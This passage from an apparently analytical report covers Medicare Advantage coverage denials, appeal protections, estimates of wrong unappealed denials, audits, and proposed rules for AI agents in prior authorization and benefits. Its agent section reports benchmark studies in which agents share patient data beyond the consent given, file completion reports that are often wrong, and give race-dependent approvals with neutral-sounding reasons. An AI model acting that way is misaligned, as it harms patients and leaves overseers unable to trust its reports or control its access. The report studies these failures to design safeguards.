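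The unfinished appeals didn't stop this case either. The court found that most of the claims concerned the promised process and could succeed without proof that any denial was wrong, so the plaintiffs didn't have to finish their appeals to bring them. For any claim that did require finished appeals, the court excused the plaintiffs, citing the medical harm of waiting, Merkley's repeated denials, and an allegation that Humana pays most of the coverage claims that reach a judge. If that allegation is true, those patients get their money without a ruling that would stop the practice.

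The court had to assume that the allegations were true, so Humana can still dispute them. Humana could also challenge the exception for unfinished appeals later. The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky has limited that exception to cases where patients would otherwise get no review at all, and Humana can argue that Merkley got a review every time she appealed.

The Kentucky court's July 2026 scheduling order set a deadline of 15 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class certification. Humana's response is due on 13 January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on 13 April. For the contract claims, the plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never needed care. A class this broad is easier to justify for a claim that Humana broke a promise about its process than for a claim that it wrongly denied care, which would require evidence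 about each patient's health. But it also makes the case less about what happened to Barrows.

Either insurer could weaken future contract claims by telling members in next year's documents that it uses software. The insurer would still have to follow the CMS rule on individual assessment, but patients need a way to enforce that rule within days, while they are still in the facility.

### What it would cost to protect patients during an appeal

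CMS could make the fast appeal safer by continuing coverage until the reviewer decides, giving patients more notice, or barring repeat terminations unless something has changed. To compare the costs, suppose a plan sends 1,000 termination notices a year and a day of care costs $500. A hundred patients appeal, 50 win, and the reviewer decides each case two days after coverage was due to end.

| Protection | Cost to the plan | Main drawback |
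|---|---|---|
| Coverage until the first decision, with no repayment | 50 losing patients × 2 days × $500 = $50,000 | More people may appeal just to get the extra days |
| Four days' notice instead of two | Up to 1,000 patients × 2 days × $500 = $1 million | The plan also pays for patients who are ready to leave |
| No repeat termination without new facts | $75,000 if it delays the proper end of care by 3 days for each of the 50 winners | The two sides may disagree about what counts as new |

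The cost in the first row excludes patients who win, because the plan owes them those days anyway. This cost depends heavily on how many people appeal. If free coverage led all 1,000 patients to appeal and 800 lost, the plan would pay $800,000, and reviewers would have ten times as many cases. Decisions might then take longer, which would raise the cost further. CMS could limit the cost by continuing coverage only until the first outside decision, not through every later appeal.

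Making patients repay the money if they lose would save the plan most of that cost. But Ruth would still be risking $500 a day, which is the problem the protection is meant to solve. Medicaid members face a similar risk when they keep their benefits during an appeal.

Longer notice looks expensive because the plan would pay for two more days for everyone. The plan could avoid much of that cost by sending the notice earlier, but a notice sent on day 8 to end coverage on day 14 would rest on a forecast of Ruth's recovery, which is what patients object to. A better solution is to warn her before making a decision. In one phone call on day 8, the coordinator could tell Ruth that she will review the case on day 12 and explain what Ruth would need to be able to do by then to go home safely. Ruth's daughter could then arrange to be there, and Ruth's therapist could have an up-to-date note ready.

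A bar on repeat terminations needs an exception for patients who have recovered. Before sending a second notice, the plan should have to state in writing what has changed since the reviewer's decision, such as Ruth climbing a flight of stairs alone on day 19, and cite the medical record. A plan might present a trivial change as a new fact, so the outside reviewer should check the claim before coverage stops. Under this rule, Merkley's plan would have had to justify each new denial in advance, instead of leaving her to get it reversed.

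In this example, continued coverage and the bar on repeat terminations would together cost $125,000, less than 1 percent of the $14.65 million cost of 1,000 average nursing facility stays. If everyone appealed and 200 won, the total would be $1.1 million, or about 7.5 percent, which is enough to affect premiums or other benefits. CMS could try both in a few regions and count the appeals before extending the protections nationwide.

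## Finding and correcting wrong denials that nobody appealed

Better protection during an appeal helps only patients who appeal, and most don't. If a plan refuses to cover a nursing facility stay and the patient goes home without appealing, usually nobody checks whether the refusal was right. Appeal statistics cover only the cases that someone chose to fight, although people often cite them as evidence of how many denials are wrong.

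### The inspector general's June 2026 figures

The best recent data come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the US health department's internal watchdog. The 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in the study denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

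naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers later reversed 97 percent of its appealed denials. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of appealed denials, according to a July 2026 letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

All of these figures concern admission, not decisions to end a stay that has already begun.

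Even patients whose appeals succeed have to wait for care. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026), from LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that appeals took six days on average and that 17 percent took ten days or more. Patients often spend those days in a hospital bed.

The same insurers reversed a far smaller share of appealed denials for other facilities: 36 percent for long-term acute care hospitals and 43 percent for rehabilitation hospitals, according to HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Individual insurers' reversal rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14 to 86 percent. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that patients appealed these denials more often, challenging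 36 percent of those for long-term acute care and 31 percent of those for rehabilitation.

### How many denials could be wrong

Suppose insurers deny 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, and assume for now that they reverse a denial only if it was wrong. At the study's rates, patients appeal 180 denials and win 171. Nobody knows how many of the other 820 denials were wrong, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 171 (17 percent) to 991 (99 percent).

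The table shows the same calculation for the other facilities and for all Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, using KFF's figures for the latter (11.5 percent of denials were appealed, and 80.7 percent of those were wholly or partly reversed).

| Denials (1,000 of each) | Appealed | Reversed | Not appealed | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 180 | 171 | 820 | 17% | 99% |
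| Rehabilitation hospital | 310 | 133 | 690 | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 360 | 130 | 640 | 13% | 77% |
| All services, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 885 | 9% | 98% |

The lowest possible share of denials that were wrong is similar for nursing facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, even though one overturn rate is 95 percent and the other is 36 percent. A high overturn rate is therefore a poor guide to how many denials were wrong overall.

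To narrow the range, someone has to check denials whether or not anyone appealed them. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Coding experts and doctors examined 247 randomly chosen prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. From their reviews, the office estimated that 13.3 percent of such denials were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent). In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's rule contains no such limit.

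Within three months, insurers had reversed wrong denials amounting to only 2.8 percent of the total, which left about four in five of the wrong denials in place.

If 13 percent of the 820 unappealed nursing denials were wrong, that adds 107 to the 171 reversals, for a total of 278, or about 28 percent. The ends of the confidence interval give 24 to 33 percent.

This is a rough guess. The 13 percent comes from 2019, before the CMS rule that restricted the criteria insurers can use. It covers every kind of service and includes denials that people appealed. Nursing facility denials may be wrong more often than average, since the 171 reversals alone come to 17 percent of the total. But the 2022 reviewers judged the requests themselves, while a reversal shows only that the insurer changed its decision.

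### KFF's two overturn rates

KFF's overturn rate for Medicare Advantage appeals was 80.7 percent for 2024 and 67 percent for 2025. KFF calculated the two figures differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the rate fell sharply. The 2024 figure comes from the number of appeals that insurers reported to CMS for all their contracts. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers. KFF averaged the percentages on those insurers' websites, weighting them by enrolment because the insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they had received.

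Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One decides 9,000 appeals and reverses 90 percent, and the other decides 1,000 and reverses 40 percent. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85 percent (8,500 of 10,000), but weighting each insurer's rate by enrolment gives 65 percent.

Real insurers' appeal rates differ by about this much. In 2024, people appealed 19.9 percent of CVS's denials and 1.6 percent of Kaiser's, and Kaiser also had the lowest overturn rate. Weighting by enrolment gives Kaiser's few appeals much more influence, so the fall to 67 percent may not reflect any change in how insurers decide appeals.

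CMS has proposed making insurers publish the numbers behind their percentages, which would fix this problem. But the proposal wouldn't make them report nursing stays separately from other services, such as MRI scans. CMS is collecting that breakdown from Medicare Advantage insurers in a voluntary pilot and expects to require it from 2027.

### The alleged 90 percent error rate of nH Predict

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90 percent, based on their claim that patients win more than nine in ten appeals. The 97 percent overturn rate for naviHealth's admission denials makes the claim about appeals plausible, but it doesn't establish the error rate.

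If people appeal naviHealth's denials at the average rate, they appeal 180 of every 1,000 and win 175. For 900 of the 1,000 denials to be wrong, 725 of the 820 unappealed ones, or 88 percent, would have to be wrong too. At the 2022 study's error rate, 107 of the unappealed denials would be wrong, and the overall error rate would be about 28 percent. An overall error rate of 90 percent is possible, but showing it would require evidence from the unappealed cases.

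It would also be an error rate for denials, not for the tool. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need, including patients whose coverage the plan never cut short. If UnitedHealth is right that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023, the tool played no part in the company's June 2024 admission denials.

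### Why insurers reverse their own denials

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says that the inspector general's reports lack context. As Becker's reported in *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, AHIP argues that many denials have administrative causes, such as an out-of-network facility, and that insurers often reverse a denial because the doctor's office later sends information that was missing from the original request.

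Missing pages probably do explain some reversals, but that's less reassuring than AHIP suggests. If they explain many of the 171 reversals, they probably also explain many of the 820 denials nobody appealed. Those patients would have qualified if someone had sent the page. Doctors' offices aren't always at fault, either. The 2022 reviewers found that an insurer had refused Botox for a patient's incontinence on the grounds that it lacked records of earlier treatment, though those records were already in its file.

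KFF instead suggests that Medicare Advantage plans overturn denials to protect their star ratings, which are public quality scores. A plan's rating falls if it upholds its own denial and then loses at the automatic independent review, so a plan that expects few appeals may prefer to give in to the people who do appeal. Insurers overturn fewer denials where no automatic outside review exists (47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the federal marketplace), which fits this explanation, though those programmes differ from Medicare Advantage in many other ways. Plans may also defend denials of long-term acute care more strongly because a stay costs traditional Medicare $43,000 on average, compared with $16,000 in a nursing facility.

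If KFF's explanation is right, insurers reversed some denials that were correct, and the true minimum for nursing facilities is below 17 percent. Insurers could help settle this by recording whether the evidence that decided each successful appeal was already in the file when they first denied coverage.

### Who appeals

Whether someone appeals depends partly on how much help they have, so the 820 may not all involve weak cases. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the head of a nursing home chain who had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays and said they won every time. Those residents had help from someone who knew the system and whose business benefited if they stayed.

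Many patients have nobody to help them appeal. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* says that nearly a third of calls to its helpline concern denials. Some callers don't know how to begin an appeal, and others can't wait for a decision. People too ill or confused to phone a helpline probably fare worse.

Long-term nursing home residents are a particular worry. Insurers denied 40 percent of their requests for skilled care, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, some insurers suggested that residents with conditions such as severe cognitive impairment might be unable to take part meaningfully in daily therapy. That may be a valid reason to refuse therapy in some cases, but the same impairment makes it hard to contest a wrongful refusal.

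CMS's published data can't show whether poorer or sicker people appeal less, because insurers report only totals for each contract. CMS could find out by matching individual denials and appeals with records it already holds, such as Medicaid enrollment, which usually indicates a low income. Auditors could then take larger samples from groups that rarely appeal.

### Predicting which denials people will appeal

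Information about who appeals could also help an insurer avoid appeals without making fewer mistakes. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify naviHealth cases that might lead to an appeal, according to documents obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. At a follow-up meeting in January 2023, the group noted a high level of appeals and reversals for post-acute care. It asked whether the company could flag cases likely to lead to an appeal and what it could do in its clinical review "to change the outcome of the appeal".

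The company may have wanted to make fewer mistakes. An email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process", and the group discussed collecting better medical information at the start. If the model showed that plans kept losing appeals over a missing therapy note, staff could ask for the note before deciding.

The subcommittee suggests a less generous reading, that the company may have been targeting cases people were likely to appeal rather than wrong denials in general. The phrase "change the outcome" could also mean writing denials that are harder to overturn. The documents describe discussions rather than a finished tool, and their wording is consistent with both readings.

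The difference matters because an insurer can look accurate just by predicting appeals well. Suppose 278 of the 1,000 nursing denials are wrong. If the insurer could predict exactly which 171 people would appeal and win, it could approve their requests at the start. It would then issue 829 denials, face nine appeals and lose none. Its overturn rate would fall from 95 percent to zero, but 107 people would still go without care they were entitled to.

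CVS, another large insurer, planned a model in 2020 to predict how many appeals its denials would produce, but never used it. Forecasting the total is mostly harmless, because an insurer needs it to plan staffing. A regulator should be more suspicious of a model that scores individual patients, and should ask what the insurer trained it to predict. A model trained on random audits to find wrong denials would help patients who never appeal, while one trained on past appeals would mostly help patients who resemble those who appealed before.

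### Auditing a random sample

LeadingAge reports that the inspector general plans an in-depth review of a sample of post-acute case files. The review could replace the borrowed 13 percent with a figure specific to post-acute care. Insurers and benefit agencies could run a similar audit every quarter. CMS already checks samples of denials when it audits insurers but, according to the 2022 study, doesn't calculate how often the denials are wrong.

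The auditor should choose cases at random from all the denials nobody has appealed. The Senate subcommittee recommended targeted audits of insurers whose denial rates jump. These may well find more errors than a random sample, but they can't show how common errors are across all denials. If the auditor waits for the 65-day appeal deadline to pass, the sample will include only people who didn't appeal, but by then a patient who needed rehabilitation may have lost the chance to benefit from it. Sampling a week after each denial would include a few people who were about to appeal, but the plan could still provide the care.

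Reviewers shouldn't know what the plan decided. The auditor can remove the decision and any software output from each file, and mix in some approvals so that reviewers can't assume every case is a denial. The inspector general's 2022 reviewers knew they were looking at denials. One doctor could find that care was unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree that it was necessary. That rule protected insurers from unfair criticism, but it probably left some wrong denials undetected. A more balanced method is to have two doctors judge each file separately and a third settle any disagreement.

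The reviewers should record whether the documents the plan already had were enough to justify approval. If those documents weren't enough, the auditor should ask the treating doctor for whatever was missing and have the reviewers decide again. This would show how many denials came from a mistake by the plan and how many from missing documents.

The number of files depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an expected error rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs

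*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* = 0.13 and *m* = 0.05, that comes to about 174 files. A margin of two points instead of five would require about 1,086. To get equally precise figures for two groups, such as denials by naviHealth and denials by the plan's own staff, an auditor needs about 174 files from each. If two doctors each spend half an hour on every file, reviewing 174 files takes 174 hours and costs about $26,000 at $150 an hour.

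The formula assumes a simple random sample. The 2022 study had 247 eligible cases and still had a slightly wider margin of error. This was partly because it sampled relatively few cases from the insurers that issued the most denials, to avoid overburdening them, and then had to weight the results.

### Correcting every case with the same error

An error found in the sample may have affected many people outside it. In one of the 2022 cases, an insurer refused to pay $108 for physical therapy because its software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider, which made the provider look out of network. The insurer noticed only when the inspector general asked for the file. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

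When a rule is wrong, the plan can find every denial that used it, rerun those cases with the corrected rule, and reverse the decisions that change. The insurer that treated a cane and a walker as the same device could look up everyone it refused for that reason. The search should go back to the day the rule took effect, which is one reason to keep old versions of the software.

Errors of judgement take more work to find and correct. If a reviewer overlooked a therapy note, some of her other denials may also be wrong, so the plan should have someone reread a sample of them, and the rest if the sample contains many errors. Such reviews are feasible even on a large scale, since Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked more than 22,000 automated fraud findings.

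People shouldn't have to apply for money that the plan or agency can calculate itself. Robodebt's later compensation went only to people who registered, and Dutch parents with the largest losses had to wait for a second procedure. An agency that wrongly cut someone's benefit by $80 a month for ten months knows that it owes her $800 and usually knows where to send it. It needs an application only for losses it has no record of, such as a late fee on her rent.

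Money can't replace some kinds of care. A patient can still use a walker that arrives six months late, but three weeks of rehabilitation after hip surgery may no longer help by then. The plan should tell the patient that its denial was wrong, offer a new assessment, and reimburse her for any care she bought because of the denial. It should also correct its stored data, or her next request may be denied for the same reason.

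### When to suspend the system

If an audit finds even one case in which a rule contradicts the law, the agency should stop using that rule immediately, just as it should if it finds the conflict before launch. No system or human reviewer avoids scattered errors entirely, so a regulator could set a limit for them before launch. For example, it could suspend the system if an audit's estimate of the error rate is above 5 percent even at the low end of its margin of error.

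With 174 files, that would take 17 wrong denials. Seventeen is 9.8 percent of the sample, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the low end of the range is 5.4 percent. Using the low end protects an insurer from an unlucky sample. But a system with a true error rate of 8 percent would usually pass a single audit of this size, so the regulator should also combine the results of each year's audits. Four quarterly audits would contain 696 files, enough to catch such a system most of the time.

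The 5 percent limit is only an example. A regulator might accept more errors for a $40 blood test than for food aid or a nursing stay. Choosing the number in advance is important because an insurer that sets its own limit after seeing the results can always choose one it has met.

Suspension should apply only to adverse decisions. The software can keep approving requests that meet the criteria, while clinicians decide the rest from the full file without seeing the software's recommendation. A benefits agency should stop automated cuts and stop collecting the debts in question. This will cost money and may create a backlog, but the people affected keep their income while the agency finds the fault.

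### What courts and regulators can order

Most bodies that hear complaints can't correct errors for people who never complained.

| Body | What it can do | Does it help people who didn't appeal? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer or hearing officer | Reverse one decision | No | The next person gets the same error |
| Court hearing a class action | Stop a rule, require new procedures, and sometimes award money | Yes, if they belong to the class | Often takes years |
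| CMS | Require a corrective action plan, fine an insurer or impose sanctions | Yes, if the plan covers past cases | Violations have recurred |
| State insurance regulator | Limit which services need approval, where state law allows | It protects future patients | Has little power over Medicare Advantage |
| Inspector general | Investigate and make recommendations | Only if someone acts on them | Can't make CMS follow them |

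Courts have the strongest record of stopping a bad system, as in Idaho and Arkansas, but someone has to find a lawyer, obtain the evidence and keep the case going. CMS can act without waiting for a patient to sue, but its record is discouraging. In 2015 it cited 56 percent of audited insurer contracts for inappropriate denials and 45 percent for incomplete or incorrect denial letters. It imposed penalties and sanctions, but in 2018 HHS OIG reported that CMS was still finding the same types of violations at different insurers every year.

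Massachusetts tried to prevent wrong denials instead of correcting them. In 2025 it made insurers in its private market report prior authorization data for each type of service. It then barred them from requiring prior approval for many in-network services, including some they had nearly always approved, such as radiology for cancer patients. Removing the requirement works well when insurers rarely find reason to refuse. It is harder to justify for nursing facility stays, because unnecessary ones are expensive and some requests don't meet Medicare's criteria.

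CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's June 2026 recommendations, which include fixing any problems in the first review of nursing facility requests. The companion study's two recommendations remain open, with an update due on 7 December 2026. The two senators have asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients who win an appeal then receive another denial for the same or similar care.

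CMS already requires an insurer to show that it has substantially corrected the problem before CMS closes an audit. CMS could interpret this as requiring the insurer to find everyone affected by the same error, reopen their cases without an application, and pass a new random audit of denials that nobody appealed.

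## Setting rules for AI agents that decide, review or appeal

When a fixed rule is wrong, an insurer can find everyone it harmed, because the rule gave the same answer in every matching case. This is harder when an AI agent made the mistake, because an agent can approve one file and recommend refusing an identical one, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time someone complains.

### Live systems, pilots and announcements

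CMS's contractors already use AI on real requests in the WISeR pilot. Humata Health handles the requests in Oklahoma. According to HIT Consultant, Humata's AI "can only approve requests" and passes the rest to a clinician. CMS requires a clinician's review before any refusal on medical grounds.

Humana's electronic link with athenahealth, a medical records company, resolves more than 70 percent of prior authorization requests "touch-free", according to *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians* (Pennic, 2026). Ordinary software can do this by exchanging structured records, so the figure isn't evidence about AI agents.

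Other projects are still trials. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported on 4 December that Humana and Ochsner, a Louisiana hospital system, were using AI to automate most of the prior authorization request process, and that Humana was already talking to other hospital systems. In November, *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) described tests of agents that operate medical records software and insurers' websites much as a clerk would, for work that includes referrals and prior authorizations.

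Less is known about agents in benefit offices, including how they would handle the Medicaid work checks that begin in 2027. The tests described below all use medical or insurance cases, so a state can't learn from them how often an agent would overlook a payslip or an exemption. The federal memo M-25-21 doesn't require states to measure this.

### Tests of agents on insurance cases

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates the software that hospitals and insurers use. Agents were given 75 cases and a 1,290-document handbook of procedures and coverage rules. In each case, the agent had to get a treatment authorized for a hospital, review a request for an insurer, or arrange care for a patient. The best agent completed 28 percent of the cases correctly. Agents attempted each case three times, and none completed even 20 percent of the cases correctly every time. On insurer review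 alone, the best score was 41.3 percent.

An agent failed if it got any required step wrong, so the failures don't mean that the agents reached the wrong coverage decision in most cases. Poor medical or procedural judgement caused 35 percent of the failures, omitting a required final step caused 23 percent, and invented facts caused less than 1 percent.

The scores dropped under conditions closer to a working day. When GPT-5.5 had to handle 25 insurer reviews in one session, its success rate fell from 32 percent to 2.7 percent. When one agent acted for the hospital and another for the insurer, they completed none of the 23 cases correctly, usually because the medical director's decision was left unfinished. If a hospital and an insurer both plan to use agents, they should test them together.

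Newer models do better. In *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026), Claude Opus 5 worked from a checklist for each case, drawn from the insurer's policy and published standards. It attempted 25 cases of each kind once, and completed 72 percent of the hospital-side cases and 36 percent of the insurer reviews. With so few cases, its true rate on insurer reviews could be from about 20 to 55 percent. AI companies have released stronger models since.

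Agents also have trouble noticing what a file lacks. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, wrote 222 cases from South Korea's coverage rules for cancer drugs, a third of which lacked a fact that the rules required. Six models got 77.9 to 88.7 percent of all the cases right, but they recognised only 45 to 70 percent of the incomplete ones. In the rest, they usually guessed that the patient was eligible. South Korea reviews claims after treatment, so a hospital that relied on such a guess could lose the payment later.

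### Tools that write appeals

*AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes patients and doctors using AI to contest denials and medical bills. The company Claimable charges $50 to prepare an appeal. The nonprofit Counterforce Health prepares appeals for free, and its software also runs Triage Cancer's *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*.

Two AI appeal tools have promising reported success rates, but neither rate comes from a comparison of similar patients with and without the tool. GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) reports that more than 50 percent of appeals using Counterforce succeed, compared with 40 percent of appeals generally. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports a success rate of about three in four for Claimable's users.

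Ordinary reversal rates vary too much for such figures to prove anything. *Variation in medical claim denials* found that insurers and public programmes reversed between 46.4 and 72.8 percent of their initial denials, depending on the payer and type of service. Medicare Advantage plans reversed 80.7 percent of appealed denials in 2024, a higher rate than Claimable's users achieve. But *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that independent reviewers rarely reversed refusals of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Claimable handles 28 conditions, so its choice of conditions may explain much of its success.

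A better test would randomly offer the tool to some people with a denial and ordinary instructions to the rest. If the tool raised the success rate from 40 to 50 percent, about 390 appeals in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers should also count how many people in each group appeal, because the tool may help most by getting more people to do so.

The letters are fairly good. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, had ChatGPT-5 write 29 requests for kidney drugs. One contained a false statement and six had diagnosis code errors. The researchers rated the reasoning strong in 26 letters but didn't test whether an insurer would approve them. A wrong code matters a lot if the insurer's software checks codes before anyone reads the argument, as Cigna's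 PxDx does.

Some agents contact clinics and insurers themselves. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulations based on real patient-advocacy cases. Claude Opus 5 got the patient everything required in 81.6 percent of its attempts, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5 percent of them. Across all the models, the most common breach of permission was sharing a patient's information without consent. In one case, a patient let the agent contact his family doctor about a mobility scooter, and the agent used that consent to send his details to a different clinic.

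Models that read the instructions on consent still breached a permission in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 39 percent when they hadn't read them. Because instructions alone aren't enough, a patient's agent should run on software that blocks each message until the patient has agreed to its recipient. The agent's own report is also an unreliable check, since 32 percent of the reports that clearly described a case as complete were wrong.

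### What changes when an agent handles the file

The clearest evidence of inconsistent answers comes from an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) asked it to act as an insurer's medical reviewer. Every imaginary patient had the same tongue cancer, and the model had to approve either a complex reconstruction with tissue from the forearm or a simpler skin graft. They submitted each patient's case 100 times. For a 30-year-old white woman, the model approved the forearm reconstruction 54 times and the skin graft 46 times.

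The model approved the forearm reconstruction for 73 percent of 30-year-old Asian men and 30 percent of 30-year-old Black men. In its explanations, it cited better function, faster recovery or lower cost, and never race or sex. It also gave poor wound healing as a reason for each operation. An agent can therefore write a medically sensible reason that doesn't reveal what changed the answer.

The pattern wasn't stable either. When the researchers added wealth to the description, the model approved the forearm reconstruction for 57 percent of wealthy Black patients and 24 percent of wealthy white ones. The original prompt had deliberately left out details of the tumour. A complete file reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the prompt included those details and said the forearm reconstruction would work better, the model approved it for at least 98 percent of patients whatever their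 race, but for only 60 percent of people who used illegal drugs.

Asking the model why it refused someone is therefore a weak check. Changing one fact and rerunning the case many times is a better one. Stewart's proposed limit of 50 reruns would allow 25 for each version of the case, which is enough to reveal a gap like 73 versus 30 percent, but not 60 versus 54 percent.

A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In *χ-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 at arranging care for patients, but it scored 17.3 percent on insurer review, compared with 41.3 percent for the older model. Instructions don't always transfer between models. Johnson and Naimi wrote a general procedure that raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on hospital-side requests from 24 to 40 percent, but it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on insurer reviews by about 25 points out of 100.

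Because an agent gathers evidence over dozens of steps, an early mistake can affect the later ones. If the agent searches for an employer under the wrong name and finds nothing, its summary may state that the person has no other job. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the agent confirmed this or just failed to find the employer.

### If appeals become cheap

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, and people appealed about 470,000 of those denials. If AI raised the appeal rate to 50 percent, insurers would receive about two million appeals. If each took half an hour to review, they would need around 530 full-time reviewers, compared with about 120 at the current rate. At $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $154 million a year, or about $4.40 per member.

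Insurers could afford that. They would also have to pay for more care, but they already owed much of it. A state hearing office with a fixed budget would have a harder time, and people with existing cases might wait months.

One response, proposed in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus (2025)*, is to have AI predict which appeals deserve to succeed, so that administrators can deal with wrongful denials sooner. This is useful if the prediction only changes the order in which appeals are decided. Everyone should still get a decision by the legal deadline from someone who can't see the prediction. Otherwise, a person denied by one model could lose her appeal because of another model's prediction.

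### Five rules for agents

| Rule | Reason | Main cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent may approve alone but not deny | Wrong approvals cost money, while wrong denials can leave people without care | A person has to read every proposed refusal | Agents that guess "eligible" will approve too much |
| A person decides appeals without relying on the same model | The model may repeat its mistake | About half an hour per appeal | The person may miss a page that the model would find |
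| The operator keeps each model version it uses | Otherwise nobody can replay the decision | Storage and stricter contracts | Vendors withdraw old models |
| Human checking loosens only as measured error falls | A good demonstration doesn't show how the agent performs on real cases | Blind audits, repeated for new models | Retesting may delay a better model |
| People without an AI tool get equal help | Their appeal rights shouldn't depend on software | Advisers, phone lines and free tools | More help will bring more weak appeals |

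The first rule has to cover partial refusals, such as approving ten days of care instead of twenty-one, and cases closed over a missing document. To limit wrong approvals, ordinary software can check that every required fact is present before the agent starts, and auditors can recheck a random sample of the agent's approvals. An insurer could also require a person to approve the most expensive treatments.

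Good evidence supports keeping the model used in the original decision out of the appeal. In *BABA-Bench*, a model that breached a permission in a case did so again on at least one of its other two attempts 68 percent of the time. Using a different model may not help enough. In seven of the hardest cases, agents got the patient everything required 52 times but broke a rule each time, almost always by missing the same permission. An appeals officer can still use AI to search a long file, but she should reach her own provisional view before reading any model's summary.

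Old versions are easiest to keep when anyone can download the model's weights. Such models need not perform much worse than others. In Vasudevan and colleagues' tests, one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 48.9 percent of attempts, which was not statistically significantly different from the best score of 52.5 percent. With a vendor's hosted model, the agency depends on its contract to keep old versions available. The agency also needs the full audit trail, including failed searches, because a replay may take a different path.

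Retesting doesn't have to delay a better model for long. An agency can run the new model on 2,000 stored cases overnight and have staff examine the ones where the answer changes. If 5 percent change, the review takes about 17 hours at ten minutes a case. Comparing the models won't reveal mistakes they both make, so the agency still needs random audits.

Equal help matters because, according to research that Vasudevan and colleagues cite, patients with household incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. The simplest help is to accept a one-line appeal, such as "I still need this care", and make the insurer collect the medical records. People who need more should be able to phone an adviser who doesn't work for the insurer or agency. This will bring some weak appeals. The cost looks manageable for insurers, but states would need to fund their hearing offices to handle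 the extra appeals.

### Reducing human checks in stages

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah's three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. A programme with that aim could reduce its checks in stages. For example, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

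Starting with full checking is sensible, but a benefits agency needs more than a count of patients to decide when to check less. If a physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, and after 500 it could still be about 0.6 percent. An error rate of 0.6 percent might be acceptable for skin cream prescriptions, but across Medicare Advantage's 4.1 million denials it would mean about 24,600 errors.

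An agency could instead loosen its checks when the error rate falls below a limit it set in advance. At first, a person would check every approval before it took effect. After 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, staff could move to a second stage and check approvals after they took effect, and later check only a weekly sample. The agency would return to the second stage if it adopted a new model, and to full checking if the error rate rose above the limit. A person would decide refusals at every stage.

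### Daniel's case under these rules

Suppose Daniel has his Medicaid back, and in 2027 his state asks him to show that he worked in January. The state accepts earnings of at least $580, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. He earned $450 delivering for one app and $1,050 for another, and he names both on the form.

The state's agent finds the $450 in a payroll database. It searches for the second app by its brand name and finds nothing, because the company reports wages under a different legal name. Its summary gives Daniel's earnings as $450 and recommends ending his coverage. The agent can't do that itself, so the case goes to a caseworker. She opens the form, sees the second app, and assumes that Daniel didn't work for it in January. She signs the refusal without catching the missing earnings.

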